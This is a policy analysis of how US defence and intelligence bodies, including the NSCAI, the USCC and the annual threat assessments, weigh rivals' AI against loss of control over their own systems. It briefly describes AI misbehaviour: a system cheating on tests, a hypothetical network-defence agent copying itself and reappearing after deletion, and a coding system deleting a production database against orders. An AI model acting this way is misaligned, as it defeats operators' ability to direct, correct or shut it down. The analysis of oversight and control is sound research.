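# How national security establishments weigh rivals' AI against loss of control over their own

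## Two sources of AI danger and how to tell which one an agency has in mind

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies warn about two kinds of danger from artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their warnings concern what a rival state or a criminal group might do with AI, and what would follow if a rival got ahead. Less often, they raise the possibility that their own country's systems will do something nobody ordered and nobody can stop. How a government divides its attention between these dangers affects how fast it fields new systems and how long it tests them first.

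Both worries appear in American documents from early 2026. In January, the Secretary of War issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a name the US Department of Defense has also used since 2025. The Secretary told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its *Annual Threat Assessment* that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". The agencies did not rank the two dangers, as the Secretary had, or say who is responsible for maintaining control. The Secretary's statement is an order to subordinates and the agencies' is a remark in a briefing document, so they may disagree less than they seem to.

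### Harm from a rival and harm from one's own machines

*Adversary-driven risk* is harm that comes from a rival's or a criminal's AI, or from falling behind a rival. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, gave senators an example in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). In August 2025, attackers used an AI tool to run a data-extortion campaign against government, health-care and emergency-service bodies and religious institutions. The harm came from the attackers, and nothing in Gabbard's account suggests that the tool did anything they didn't intend.

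*Self-inflicted risk* is harm that a country's own AI systems do to it without any enemy's involvement. The clearest military precedent predates today's AI. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) recounts how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British jet for a hostile one. The human operator did not overrule it in time, and both crewmen died. The US Army then ordered its batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and a US Navy pilot died. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, notes that computerised early-warning systems produced numerous near-miss nuclear crises during the Cold War, and argues that future AI could fail in similar ways.

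The word "alignment" in the Pentagon's sentence comes from AI research. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. A small example is a system that cheats to get a high score on a test when its user wanted the problems solved. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research group Apollo Research, point out that current systems already do this. They distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunction. The Patriot's failure was a malfunction, because its computer had no aim of its own and misread a radar contact.

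*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot reliably stop or reverse it. Suppose a navy sets an AI agent to defend one of its networks, and the agent copies itself onto unauthorised machines and reappears each time technicians delete it. The navy has lost control of the agent, whatever the cause. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but each can occur without the other. A system that cheats but is caught and corrected by its user is misaligned and still under control, while a faulty system can run out of control without having any aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for systems that actively undermine control and for people passively ceding it.

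Experts disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Stix and colleagues compare with other definitions, describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That is broad enough to cover a coding system that wiped a whole production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude the database deletion. The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suits security officials better. It applies when a system has strayed so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo the outcome.

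Stix and colleagues deal with the disagreement by sorting events into three grades: "deviation", which is harmful but easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is hard to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They reached that figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which the Department of Homeland Security, in 2011, began to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They admit that the line is rough, and it relies on economic cost as a stand-in for severity. It is useful because it places loss of control on a scale that security agencies already apply to other disasters.

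The phrase "loss of control" can mislead. Stix and colleagues found that in American defence documents it can mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, or that someone has lost or stolen information. An official who promises to guard against loss of control may therefore be talking about theft.

### When a rival supplies the reason and one's own system does the damage

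Some cases fit neither definition cleanly. In one hypothetical case, a state's spies report that a rival will hand battle management to AI within months, so the state halves its own testing schedule and deploys first. In the next crisis, its system issues orders outside its limits, and commanders cannot switch it off without losing their picture of the battlefield. The state rushed because of the rival, but its own system caused the damage, and the rival may never have been as close to deployment as the spies said.

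A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger for each country is that a perceived race "will prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems". The essay dismissed the idea of robot uprisings and attributed the threat to humans, so a reader can accept its whole argument without believing that machines will turn on anyone.

How an agency classifies such a case matters because the two dangers call for opposite remedies. The state should go faster if the problem is the rival, but if the problem is the untested system, it should slow down or reach an understanding with the rival so that both can. Agencies should therefore record why the state hurried separately from what caused the harm.

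Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, finds a precedent in 1914. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation let the European powers field huge armies quickly, which put pressure on each to move first. According to Breaking Defense, Germany's plans were so interwoven that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard the Kaiser had lost much of his control, since he could no longer choose which war to fight. The paper adds that control comes in levels, and that people can lose some of it to AI far less capable than any superintelligence.

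Danzig set out the wider argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepted that the US military has good reasons to seek technological superiority but denied that superiority is the same as security. He argued that complex and opaque technologies produce accidents, unintended effects and sabotage, so that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". Deterrence does not prevent accidents, because they have no attacker to discourage. He also put little faith in keeping a human "in the loop", the usual official reassurance. He wanted the military to shift some of its effort from planning against malice to planning against mistakes, to design systems that recover well from failure, and to work with opponents on shared reporting and controls, since their accidents could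 also harm the United States. He could not say how large the danger was, and he held that nobody could estimate it reliably. He had ties to the national security establishment, and a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from two government research agencies joined him at the CNAS launch. He still wanted the Pentagon to work on AI, and said in ChinaTalk's interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that it needs "to get out of bed".

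### Who writes the documents and whom they bind

A *national security establishment* consists of a state's defence, intelligence and security bodies, together with the commissions and committees that advise and oversee them. In the United States, the main parts are the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The heads of the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency joined Gabbard at the March hearing. The Senate committee they addressed is also part of the establishment, because it oversees intelligence agencies.

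These bodies' publications differ greatly in force. A *threat assessment* is an official judgement of which dangers a country faces and how serious they are. American law requires one every year, but its purpose is to inform, and it commits nobody to act. A strategy is an order from the head of a department and reaches only as far as that person's authority. The Secretary of War could use the January memorandum to set deadlines and create a board that waives rules, but the board can waive only "non-statutory requirements", and Congress provided the extra money. A statute goes further because it can create an office, forbid a practice or demand a report, and it stays in force when the officials change. It cannot ensure that the report is good, and a duty that Congress does not fund may not be carried out. An advisory commission binds no one, and its recommendations matter once a legislator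 copies them into a bill or an official adopts them.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions, put to each body in turn, bring out which danger it has in mind:

1. Whom or what does it name as the source of harm? The answer may be a foreign state, a criminal or one of its own side's machines.
2. What remedy does it propose? Faster adoption and export controls are answers to a rival. Longer testing and a working off switch are answers to an accident.
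3. Who is responsible for loss of control? There may be a named official with the power to halt a system, or there may be nobody.
4. What gives way when speed and control conflict? Almost every agency wants both, so its answer shows only where it has had to choose.

The number of words a document spends on each danger is only weak evidence of which one the agency has in mind. A threat assessment exists largely to describe foreigners, so most of it will be about them whatever its writers think of their own side's AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community also concentrates on the coming year, which leaves less room for dangers that build slowly. Some of the relevant text is in the January memorandum's classified annex. Writers may also omit a danger because they don't know about it. A working group at the Institute for Security and Technology judged that policymakers generally did not know what loss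 of control was, and two exercises that the institute ran to test this supported that judgment.

An office, a budget or a deadline is better evidence than a sentence about the importance of human control, because each commits the agency to something. Money spent on testing can't be spent on aircraft, and a named official can be blamed. The Department of War applies much the same standard to work it cares about. Each of its leading AI projects has a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and six months to produce a first demonstration. Offices can go unstaffed and officials can miss deadlines, but somebody can check afterwards whether either happened, which isn't possible with a general statement.

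Procedures are also evidence of this firmer kind, and what they show can be surprising. Danzig's report reproduces a checklist from Jason Matheny, then head of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, for use before launching a new programme. Its six questions are how soon a competitor could weaponise the technology, whether America would regret having developed it if someone stole or copied it, how foreign intelligence might misread the programme, whether defences could come first, how to make theft and copying harder, and which outside critics to consult. Five are about what other people might do with the technology or how they might interpret it. None directly addresses what happens if it fails in American hands, although the critics might raise it.

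## Two congressional commissions and the call for a Manhattan Project

Two commissions that advise Congress have argued that the United States needs more and better AI because of China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in March 2021 and called for the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a permanent body, asked Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Parts of two chapters in the NSCAI's report covered ways American systems might fail, but the USCC attached no safeguard against failure to its far more ambitious proposal.

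### What the first commission feared from American systems

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the NSCAI, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as well as Jason Matheny, whose checklist for new intelligence programmes dealt mostly with what rivals might do. The commission was always likely to call for more AI, because Congress had asked it how to advance the technology to meet the country's security needs.

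NSCAI's *Final Report* has sixteen chapters in two parts. Part I, on defending the country, covers enemy cyberattacks, disinformation and drones, and how American agencies should use AI themselves. Part II, on winning the technology competition, covers research money, skilled immigrants, patents and chips. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted non-defence research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. The executive summary discusses unreliable American systems only under Part I. Its argument for speed, under Part II, does not address whether a faster programme would leave less time for testing.

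The commissioners discussed failure most fully in the seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The term *justified confidence* comes from an international engineering standard and means that people should have good grounds for depending on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The commissioners thought those grounds were missing because AI systems were brittle in unfamiliar conditions, their limits were hard to predict, and operators tended to trust them too much or too little. They concluded that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing. They also wanted designs that limit the damage when a component fails, and monitoring that continues after a system enters service. Agencies had to show that they could catch serious flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters".

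These risks are self-inflicted, but nearly all are malfunctions. The commissioners said little about misalignment. They also had a practical reason to care about reliability. If systems often failed, they wrote, "leaders will not adopt them", operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. By this reasoning, testing speeds adoption. That may be true over several years, but it doesn't help an official who has a deadline and a promising system that needs six more months of tests. The commissioners asked how much confidence in a machine is enough, but left the answer to the people who use it.

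The commissioners were more confident about weapons. In the fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that its autonomous weapons were safe, reliable and lawful. The main one was Directive 3000.09, a 2012 policy that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the forces field it. The commissioners did not think a person had to approve every step of an attack. Once a commander had authorised a strike on a group of targets, the weapon could complete the later steps alone, with more frequent human checks in a city than under the sea.

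This confidence is hard to reconcile with the seventh chapter, where the same commissioners found that traditional testing could not provide assurance about AI. A review that relies on test results can be no better than the tests. The commissioners dealt with this problem by referring readers of the weapons chapter to the seventh for advice on how to adapt the tests.

The commissioners expected worse of other countries. Russia and China had published nothing like the directive, and Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned vehicles into combat in Syria. The commissioners saw that competition could push states to field untested systems and leave people less time to oversee decisions to fire. But they raised this danger when discussing rivals, warning that the United States could not assume other countries would test properly. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because states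 had not agreed on a definition, inspectors could not verify compliance without reading the weapons' code, and Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts their position with that of human rights and arms control advocates, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons would comply with the laws of war.

The NSCAI asked the United States to declare publicly that only human beings may authorise a nuclear launch, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they would still help, because each state would have less reason to automate its launch system if it believed the others had not. They also wanted talks with both rivals about how unsafe AI could escalate a crisis. American policy later moved in this direction. The Pentagon's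 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included a commitment to keep a human "in the loop", and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The commissioners still wanted AI in nuclear early warning, where they hoped it might eliminate false detections like those that caused several Cold War near misses. Even if a person makes the launch decision, as promised, an AI's mistake could reach that person.

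The NSCAI gave AGI about a paragraph in a January 2021 draft, which described it as a goal of some researchers and called breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The commission expected such systems to have enormous effects on the economy, society and security, and it encouraged the government to work towards them. The passage did not address whether people could control them. The final report's opening essay, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, also has a short passage on more general AI. Commissioners who expected AGI in several decades had little reason to plan for losing control of it. This justification for not planning was much weaker by late 2024, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and several leading companies were openly trying to build AGI.

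### The USCC's first recommendation

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to "monitor, investigate, and report" on the security implications of economic relations with China. According to the USCC's *2024 Executive Summary*, the commissioners held six hearings that year and heard 59 witnesses. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, counted 32 recommendations in the annual report and noted that the one on AGI came first.

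USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the third chapter of the commission's report, called on Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These standards differ, because a system could match a competent lawyer, chemist and programmer without surpassing the best of them. Congress would therefore not have known when AGI had been reached.

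The commissioners asked for two specific measures. The first was broad authority and funding for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, and a company is more likely to build an expensive facility if the government has promised to buy from it for several years. The second was a "DX rating" for items that AI development needs. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders ahead of a supplier's other business. A factory with a DX order for chips would have to fill it before its commercial orders and most other military ones. The commissioners gave no budget or timetable and did not name an agency to run the project.

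The commissioners set no safety conditions either. Neither the recommendation nor the chapter's key findings mention loss of control, misalignment or testing AI systems. The commissioners did consider safety in other contexts. They wanted Congress's auditors to investigate whether safety certificates for Chinese consumer products and medical devices were reliable. They also asked Congress to consider restricting or banning advanced humanoid robots that Chinese entities control, along with grid batteries that technicians can service remotely. They worried that someone in China might be able to direct the robots, but expressed no similar concern that Americans might be unable to direct a much more capable system of their own.

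### How good was the evidence of a Chinese race?

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about the AI industry, answered the same day that the report contained no evidence for this. He found only a handful of references to AGI in nearly 800 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Lovely argued that a commission proposing an arms race should have presented its best evidence, though he did not claim that China was not racing. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

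The USCC's account of Chinese AI largely supports him. The commissioners cited a Google program's defeat of China's top Go player in 2017, a national plan from the same year to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the premier's 2024 "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy. They reported an estimate that state-led investment in China's semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and they devoted several pages to Huawei's chips and software. This is good evidence that China wants a strong AI industry and a modern army, but it is not evidence of a programme to build AGI.

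Some of the commissioners' evidence suggests that China was struggling. They wrote that the United States led the world in AI models and that China was having "mixed success" overall. They cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. They also quoted researchers who found that most of the government's investment funds for strategic industries "fail to live up to their ambitions".

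The chapter's notes and hearings do not establish that China is racing to AGI. The footnotes to the account of China's AI aims and chips cover types of machine learning, local chip subsidies and units of computing power. The chapter also draws on a February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, which Helberg co-chaired. Ngor Luong testified there for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that has published the testimony. Luong reviewed investment trends, the institutions behind China's commercial AI and the country's AI rules. This material could inform a broader judgement about Chinese industry.

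Lovely also accused the commissioners of technical mistakes. At least one is easy to confirm, because they referred to "ChatGPT-3", a model that never existed. The error suggests that no specialist read the draft closely, but it is not evidence about what China is doing.

Some better evidence was available, which makes its absence from the argument more surprising. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that in Chinese can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In the same passage, it called for attention to the risks. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, had said in interviews that the company's goal was AGI. One company's ambition and a phrase in a party statement are far from a national race, but they are more relevant to Helberg's claim than a Go match is.

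### The commissioners' defence

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, and Randall Schriver, the vice chair, defended it in an interview with Axios in early 2025. DeepSeek's latest model had just surprised many Americans with its quality. Kuiken argued that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

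This reasoning supports much of Lovely's point, because it justifies racing without evidence that the other side is racing. It is sensible advice about preparation, since intelligence agencies do miss things. It is a weaker case for a crash programme, because no finding about China could count against it and a Chinese planner could apply the same reasoning to the United States. China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, had already listed the AGI project among the report's measures against China, alongside a proposal to revoke the country's normal trade status.

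Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that most people would rather the American government had the capability, and added, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." There were "definitely risks along the way", he said, and people would have to confront them. Kuiken addressed which government should own AGI rather than whether its owner could control it, and American ownership is worth much less if the United States can't control it.

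When asked whether a race to AGI called for more regulation, Schriver said the administration's light touch did not worry him. He would be more concerned if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". The Secretary of War ranked the two dangers in the same order a year later, in the January 2026 memorandum.

### What Congress and the President did with the idea

The commission's emphasis had shifted by the following year. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) drew on hearings that covered subjects including industrial policy, China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea, Southeast Asia, space and energy. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the commission's call for a large technology initiative now centred on quantum technology. The commissioners predicted that whoever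 leads "in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would have great power.

A few days later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a single platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials.

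The Genesis Mission has little in common with the USCC's proposal beyond the comparison to the Manhattan Project. Its stated purpose is scientific discovery, and the order's goals do not include building AGI. The order's security requirements cover classified information, supply chains and cyberattacks, and mostly protect against outsiders. The President also made the work subject to available funds, since only Congress can appropriate money.

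In the budget law of July 2025, Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and to begin work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. Even this small programme raises a question of control, because a system that improves itself is harder to test: the version in use may differ from the version that passed the tests. By the end of 2025 Congress had not created the AGI programme that the USCC wanted, though in December it told the Pentagon to plan for AGI.

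Private investment may explain some of the lack of urgency. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money.

### Where the comparison with the Manhattan Project fits

Kuiken told Axios that the comparison was about contracts, and on that point it fits well. The Army built the atomic bomb through companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, secured access to the highest wartime priority rating for its supplies soon after his appointment. A DX rating would serve a similar purpose today.

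The fear of a rival also fits the analogy, although it does not help the USCC's case. Many of the scientists joined because they believed Germany might get the bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once it was clear Germany had no bomb, but the work continued. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years.

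The comparison is poor in other ways. Groves's scientists knew what they were trying to make, and a single test in the desert could show whether they had succeeded. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the USCC's definition does not provide one. The wartime government also controlled the work from the start and was its only customer, whereas AI companies have their own investors, products and foreign users. The NSCAI had already written in 2021 that AI was not a single breakthrough and that the competition was unlike the race to the moon.

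The most important difference for loss of control is that a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off, while an AGI system could plan and act without detailed instructions. That ability would make the system useful, but its operators would have to keep it within limits for as long as it ran.

### Compton's three in a million

The Manhattan Project did examine one self-inflicted risk with care. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, the reaction would spread and burn the entire atmosphere.

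Robert Oppenheimer, who led the study of bomb design, travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, the physicist he reported to, that a bomb might ignite the air or the sea. Compton recalled in a memoir that they agreed nobody should ever make one unless calculations reliably showed this could not happen. He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon found that the energy would escape too quickly for the reaction to spread.

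The famous number comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. The figure was mainly the most risk he would accept in this account, though writers often repeat it as his estimate of the danger. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated a probability, because the physics ruled the reaction out. The number is therefore doubtful, but there is better evidence that a scientist raised the danger, the person in charge made further work depend on whether it was real, and physicists then investigated it.

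Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely even under assumptions that favoured it, but they thought the argument was complex enough to deserve more work. Weapons scientists could get such calculations wrong. In 1954 they expected Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

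The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate their own "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of a very powerful system. This would be much harder than Bethe's calculation, which could draw on measured properties of nuclei and a well-tested theory of radiation. No comparable theory predicts whether a highly capable AI system will stay within its limits, and experts' estimates differ so widely that a project could pick one to suit its plans.

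A government could still copy Compton's procedure by deciding, before the work begins, what finding would stop it and who would make that decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) shows how someone might begin to do this. It proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The first priority is to keep assessing how difficult alignment is and whether the project is on course to solve it. The USCC could have added a sentence recommending such assessments and still called for a race.

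### The four questions put to both commissions

| Question | NSCAI, 2021 | USCC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Chiefly China, Russia and other attackers, but also unreliable American systems | China, if it gets ahead |
| Remedy | Faster adoption and more research, with new testing methods and talks with rivals | Multiyear contracts and a DX rating |
| Who is responsible for loss of control | Senior "Responsible AI" officials for failures in general, with no stated power to halt a system | Nobody |
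| What gives way when speed and control conflict | Agencies decide case by case, except that humans must authorise nuclear launches | Control, which people will discuss along the way |

In 2021 only the Pentagon had a dedicated official for responsible AI, and staff elsewhere mostly did the job part-time as volunteers. The NSCAI wanted a full-time senior official in every department critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services. These officials would run training, advise on policy and shape purchasing. The NSCAI also proposed a review mechanism for the riskiest systems but did not say whether the reviewers could stop one, and officials who can only advise have little leverage over a commander with a deadline.

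The last answer for the USCC relies on Kuiken's interview as well as the report, since the commissioners did not address the conflict in their recommendation. Their mandate partly excuses the omission, because Congress asked them to study China, and such a study will naturally find Chinese dangers. But their first recommendation laid out an American project, which made them responsible for considering what could go wrong with it.

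## The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment

The USCC's commissioners were willing to race China without waiting for the intelligence agencies to confirm that China was racing. Those agencies assess threats to the country each year in the *Annual Threat Assessment*. The March 2026 edition mentions control of AI in two sentences, neither of which identifies anything specific for officials to watch for.

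The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the eighteen organisations that make up the US intelligence community. The U.S. Code requires the director to send four congressional committees a report on "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States" by the first Monday of February each year. FindLaw's *Annual reports on worldwide threats* reproduces the provision that lets the committees then question the director in public and move to a closed session for secret material. In 2026 the agencies missed the deadline by about six weeks.

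The agencies put drug gangs, migration and terrorism first in the 2026 edition, which covers threats over the next year. AI appears on page 12, after the Arctic.

### Two sentences about control

About half of the roughly 360-word passage on AI concerns competition. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage", the benefits of reaching a technology first, but did not explain what those benefits are or how long they last. The agencies described domestic chipmaking as a priority for both the United States and China, because the largest models need advanced chips and few regions can make them. They judged China the most capable competitor and wrote that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, helped by its talent, data, public money and foreign partnerships.

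The sentence about keeping "control of the machines" ends an opening paragraph that mostly defines AI. That sentence also mentions "how AI is used", so it covers people who misuse AI as well as systems that escape their operators. The other sentence follows a list of military and intelligence uses, including targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. The agencies wrote that these uses need "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment. This sentence is more useful because it puts engineering before deployment. Two months earlier, the Secretary of War had told commanders to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

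Neither sentence identifies whose AI systems might escape control, how likely that is, or what an analyst would see if it had begun. A senator who wanted to follow up would not know which company, country or type of system to ask about. Intelligence writing normally supplies such details. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' standard for analysis, defines "probably" as a chance of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" as at least 95 percent. Both terms appear often in the 2026 edition but not in the AI passage. The agencies were more specific about Taiwan, judging that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027.

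Gabbard went a little further when she presented the assessment to the Senate, warning of machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". That wording makes the machine itself the source of harm. But she did not say which machines she meant, and her description would fit a Chinese drone swarm as well as an American company's software.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) drew attention to the assessment's warning about autonomy, while Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praised the agencies for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations".

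### How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026

In its 2023 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". A very similar sentence in its *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) refers only to norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics, and omits dangerous outcomes. The 2024 edition instead lists deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons as "unintended consequences" of AI, though people would most likely produce all of these on purpose. Defense One describes passages in the 2025 edition on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, and on China's strategy to overtake the United States by 2030.

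| Edition | Source of harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The rapid spread of the technology, and adversaries who collect data and buy advanced tools | None, though the agencies imply that companies and governments should set norms sooner |
| 2024 | People who misuse AI, with China and Russia named as users | None |
| 2025 | China, which aims to lead by 2030, and Russia, which uses AI in war | None in Defense One's account |
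| 2026 | Rivals, chiefly China, and in two sentences machines with no stated owner | American leadership, and careful engineering before broad deployment |

The technology pages of the 2023 and 2024 editions do not mention people losing control of machines, so the 2026 remarks are an advance. But Defense One found no meaningful mention in 2026 of AI's role in election interference or disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had discussed with Congress in 2024. It noted that the Trump administration had since dismantled efforts against misinformation. A danger's absence from the assessment therefore does not necessarily mean that it has shrunk.

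### What the agencies wrote about satellites

The agencies were more forthcoming about the effects of American conduct in space. They wrote that improvements to US satellite systems "will pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors". A *security dilemma* arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened, so that all end up less safe. As the United States makes its satellites safer and more capable, competitors probably respond with new weapons and more aggressive strategies, which add risks of escalation. The agencies reasoned similarly about Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, judging that Chinese officials probably fear it would make Washington quicker to use force in a crisis.

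The Annual Threat Assessment comes close to this reasoning in its AI pages, which say that the American lead is "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems". But it does not address whether rivals trying to catch up might test their systems less, or whether the United States might do the same to stay ahead.

Even a full account of this kind would cover only part of the problem, because a security dilemma depends on how foreigners react. The assessment would still omit any failure of an American system that involved no foreigners.

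### Outside the mandate, or too small a risk?

One explanation for the thin treatment of loss of control is that the subject falls outside the agencies' remit. American law defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people, and about international terrorism. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it barred the agency from internal security work. American companies build the most capable AI systems, so an analyst judging whether one might escape would need those companies' test results and security logs. Foreign intelligence agencies have no general authority to collect such records, and many Americans would object if they did.

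This may explain why the agencies did not assess American AI companies, but not why they left out Chinese ones. A Chinese company could also lose control of a system, which could then reach American networks. The agencies have been asked to assess a rival's safety before. An older law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Additional annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence*, required the director to report every year on the safety and security of Russia's nuclear facilities and forces, including the reliability of controls.

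The mandate is also broader than this explanation suggests. Congress asked about "worldwide" threats, and the FBI, which works mainly inside the United States, belongs to the intelligence community. The 2026 edition covers gang members in the United States and attackers in New Orleans and Boulder, though the agencies tied them to foreign groups or ideologies. It also covers one type of accident, the "unintentional release of pathogens", which the agencies warned could result from advances in biotechnology. The 2023 edition had chapters on climate change and health.

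The agencies may instead have considered loss of control and judged the risk small, or unlikely to matter within a year. Their foreword cautioned against thinking that every problem worldwide directly threatens the United States. Even the Institute for Security and Technology, which takes the danger seriously, conceded in February 2026 that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist.

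The one-year horizon cannot fully explain why the assessment doesn't discuss loss of control. The agencies forecast how many missiles could threaten the United States in 2035, and they wrote several paragraphs about a code-breaking quantum computer that nobody has built. They described what such a machine could do, acknowledged that the timing was unclear and listed the obstacles. They could have written about loss of control in the same way.

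The President's priorities may matter as much as either explanation. Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed the structure of priorities in the National Security Strategy. The 2026 edition has no chapter on climate or health, although the agencies wrote it under the same law as the 2023 edition.

A member of one of the four committees could ask the director, in open session, whether the agencies have ever estimated the chance of loss of control. The answer could show whether they consider the question outside their remit or have studied it and found loss of control unlikely. An estimate may already exist in secret, because the law allows a classified annex, as PolicyRisk's *Annual Reports on Worldwide Threats* explains. If the annex assessed Chinese laboratories but left out American ones, that would suggest the agencies were limited by their mandate, whereas a low estimate for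 both countries would suggest they had judged the risk to be small.

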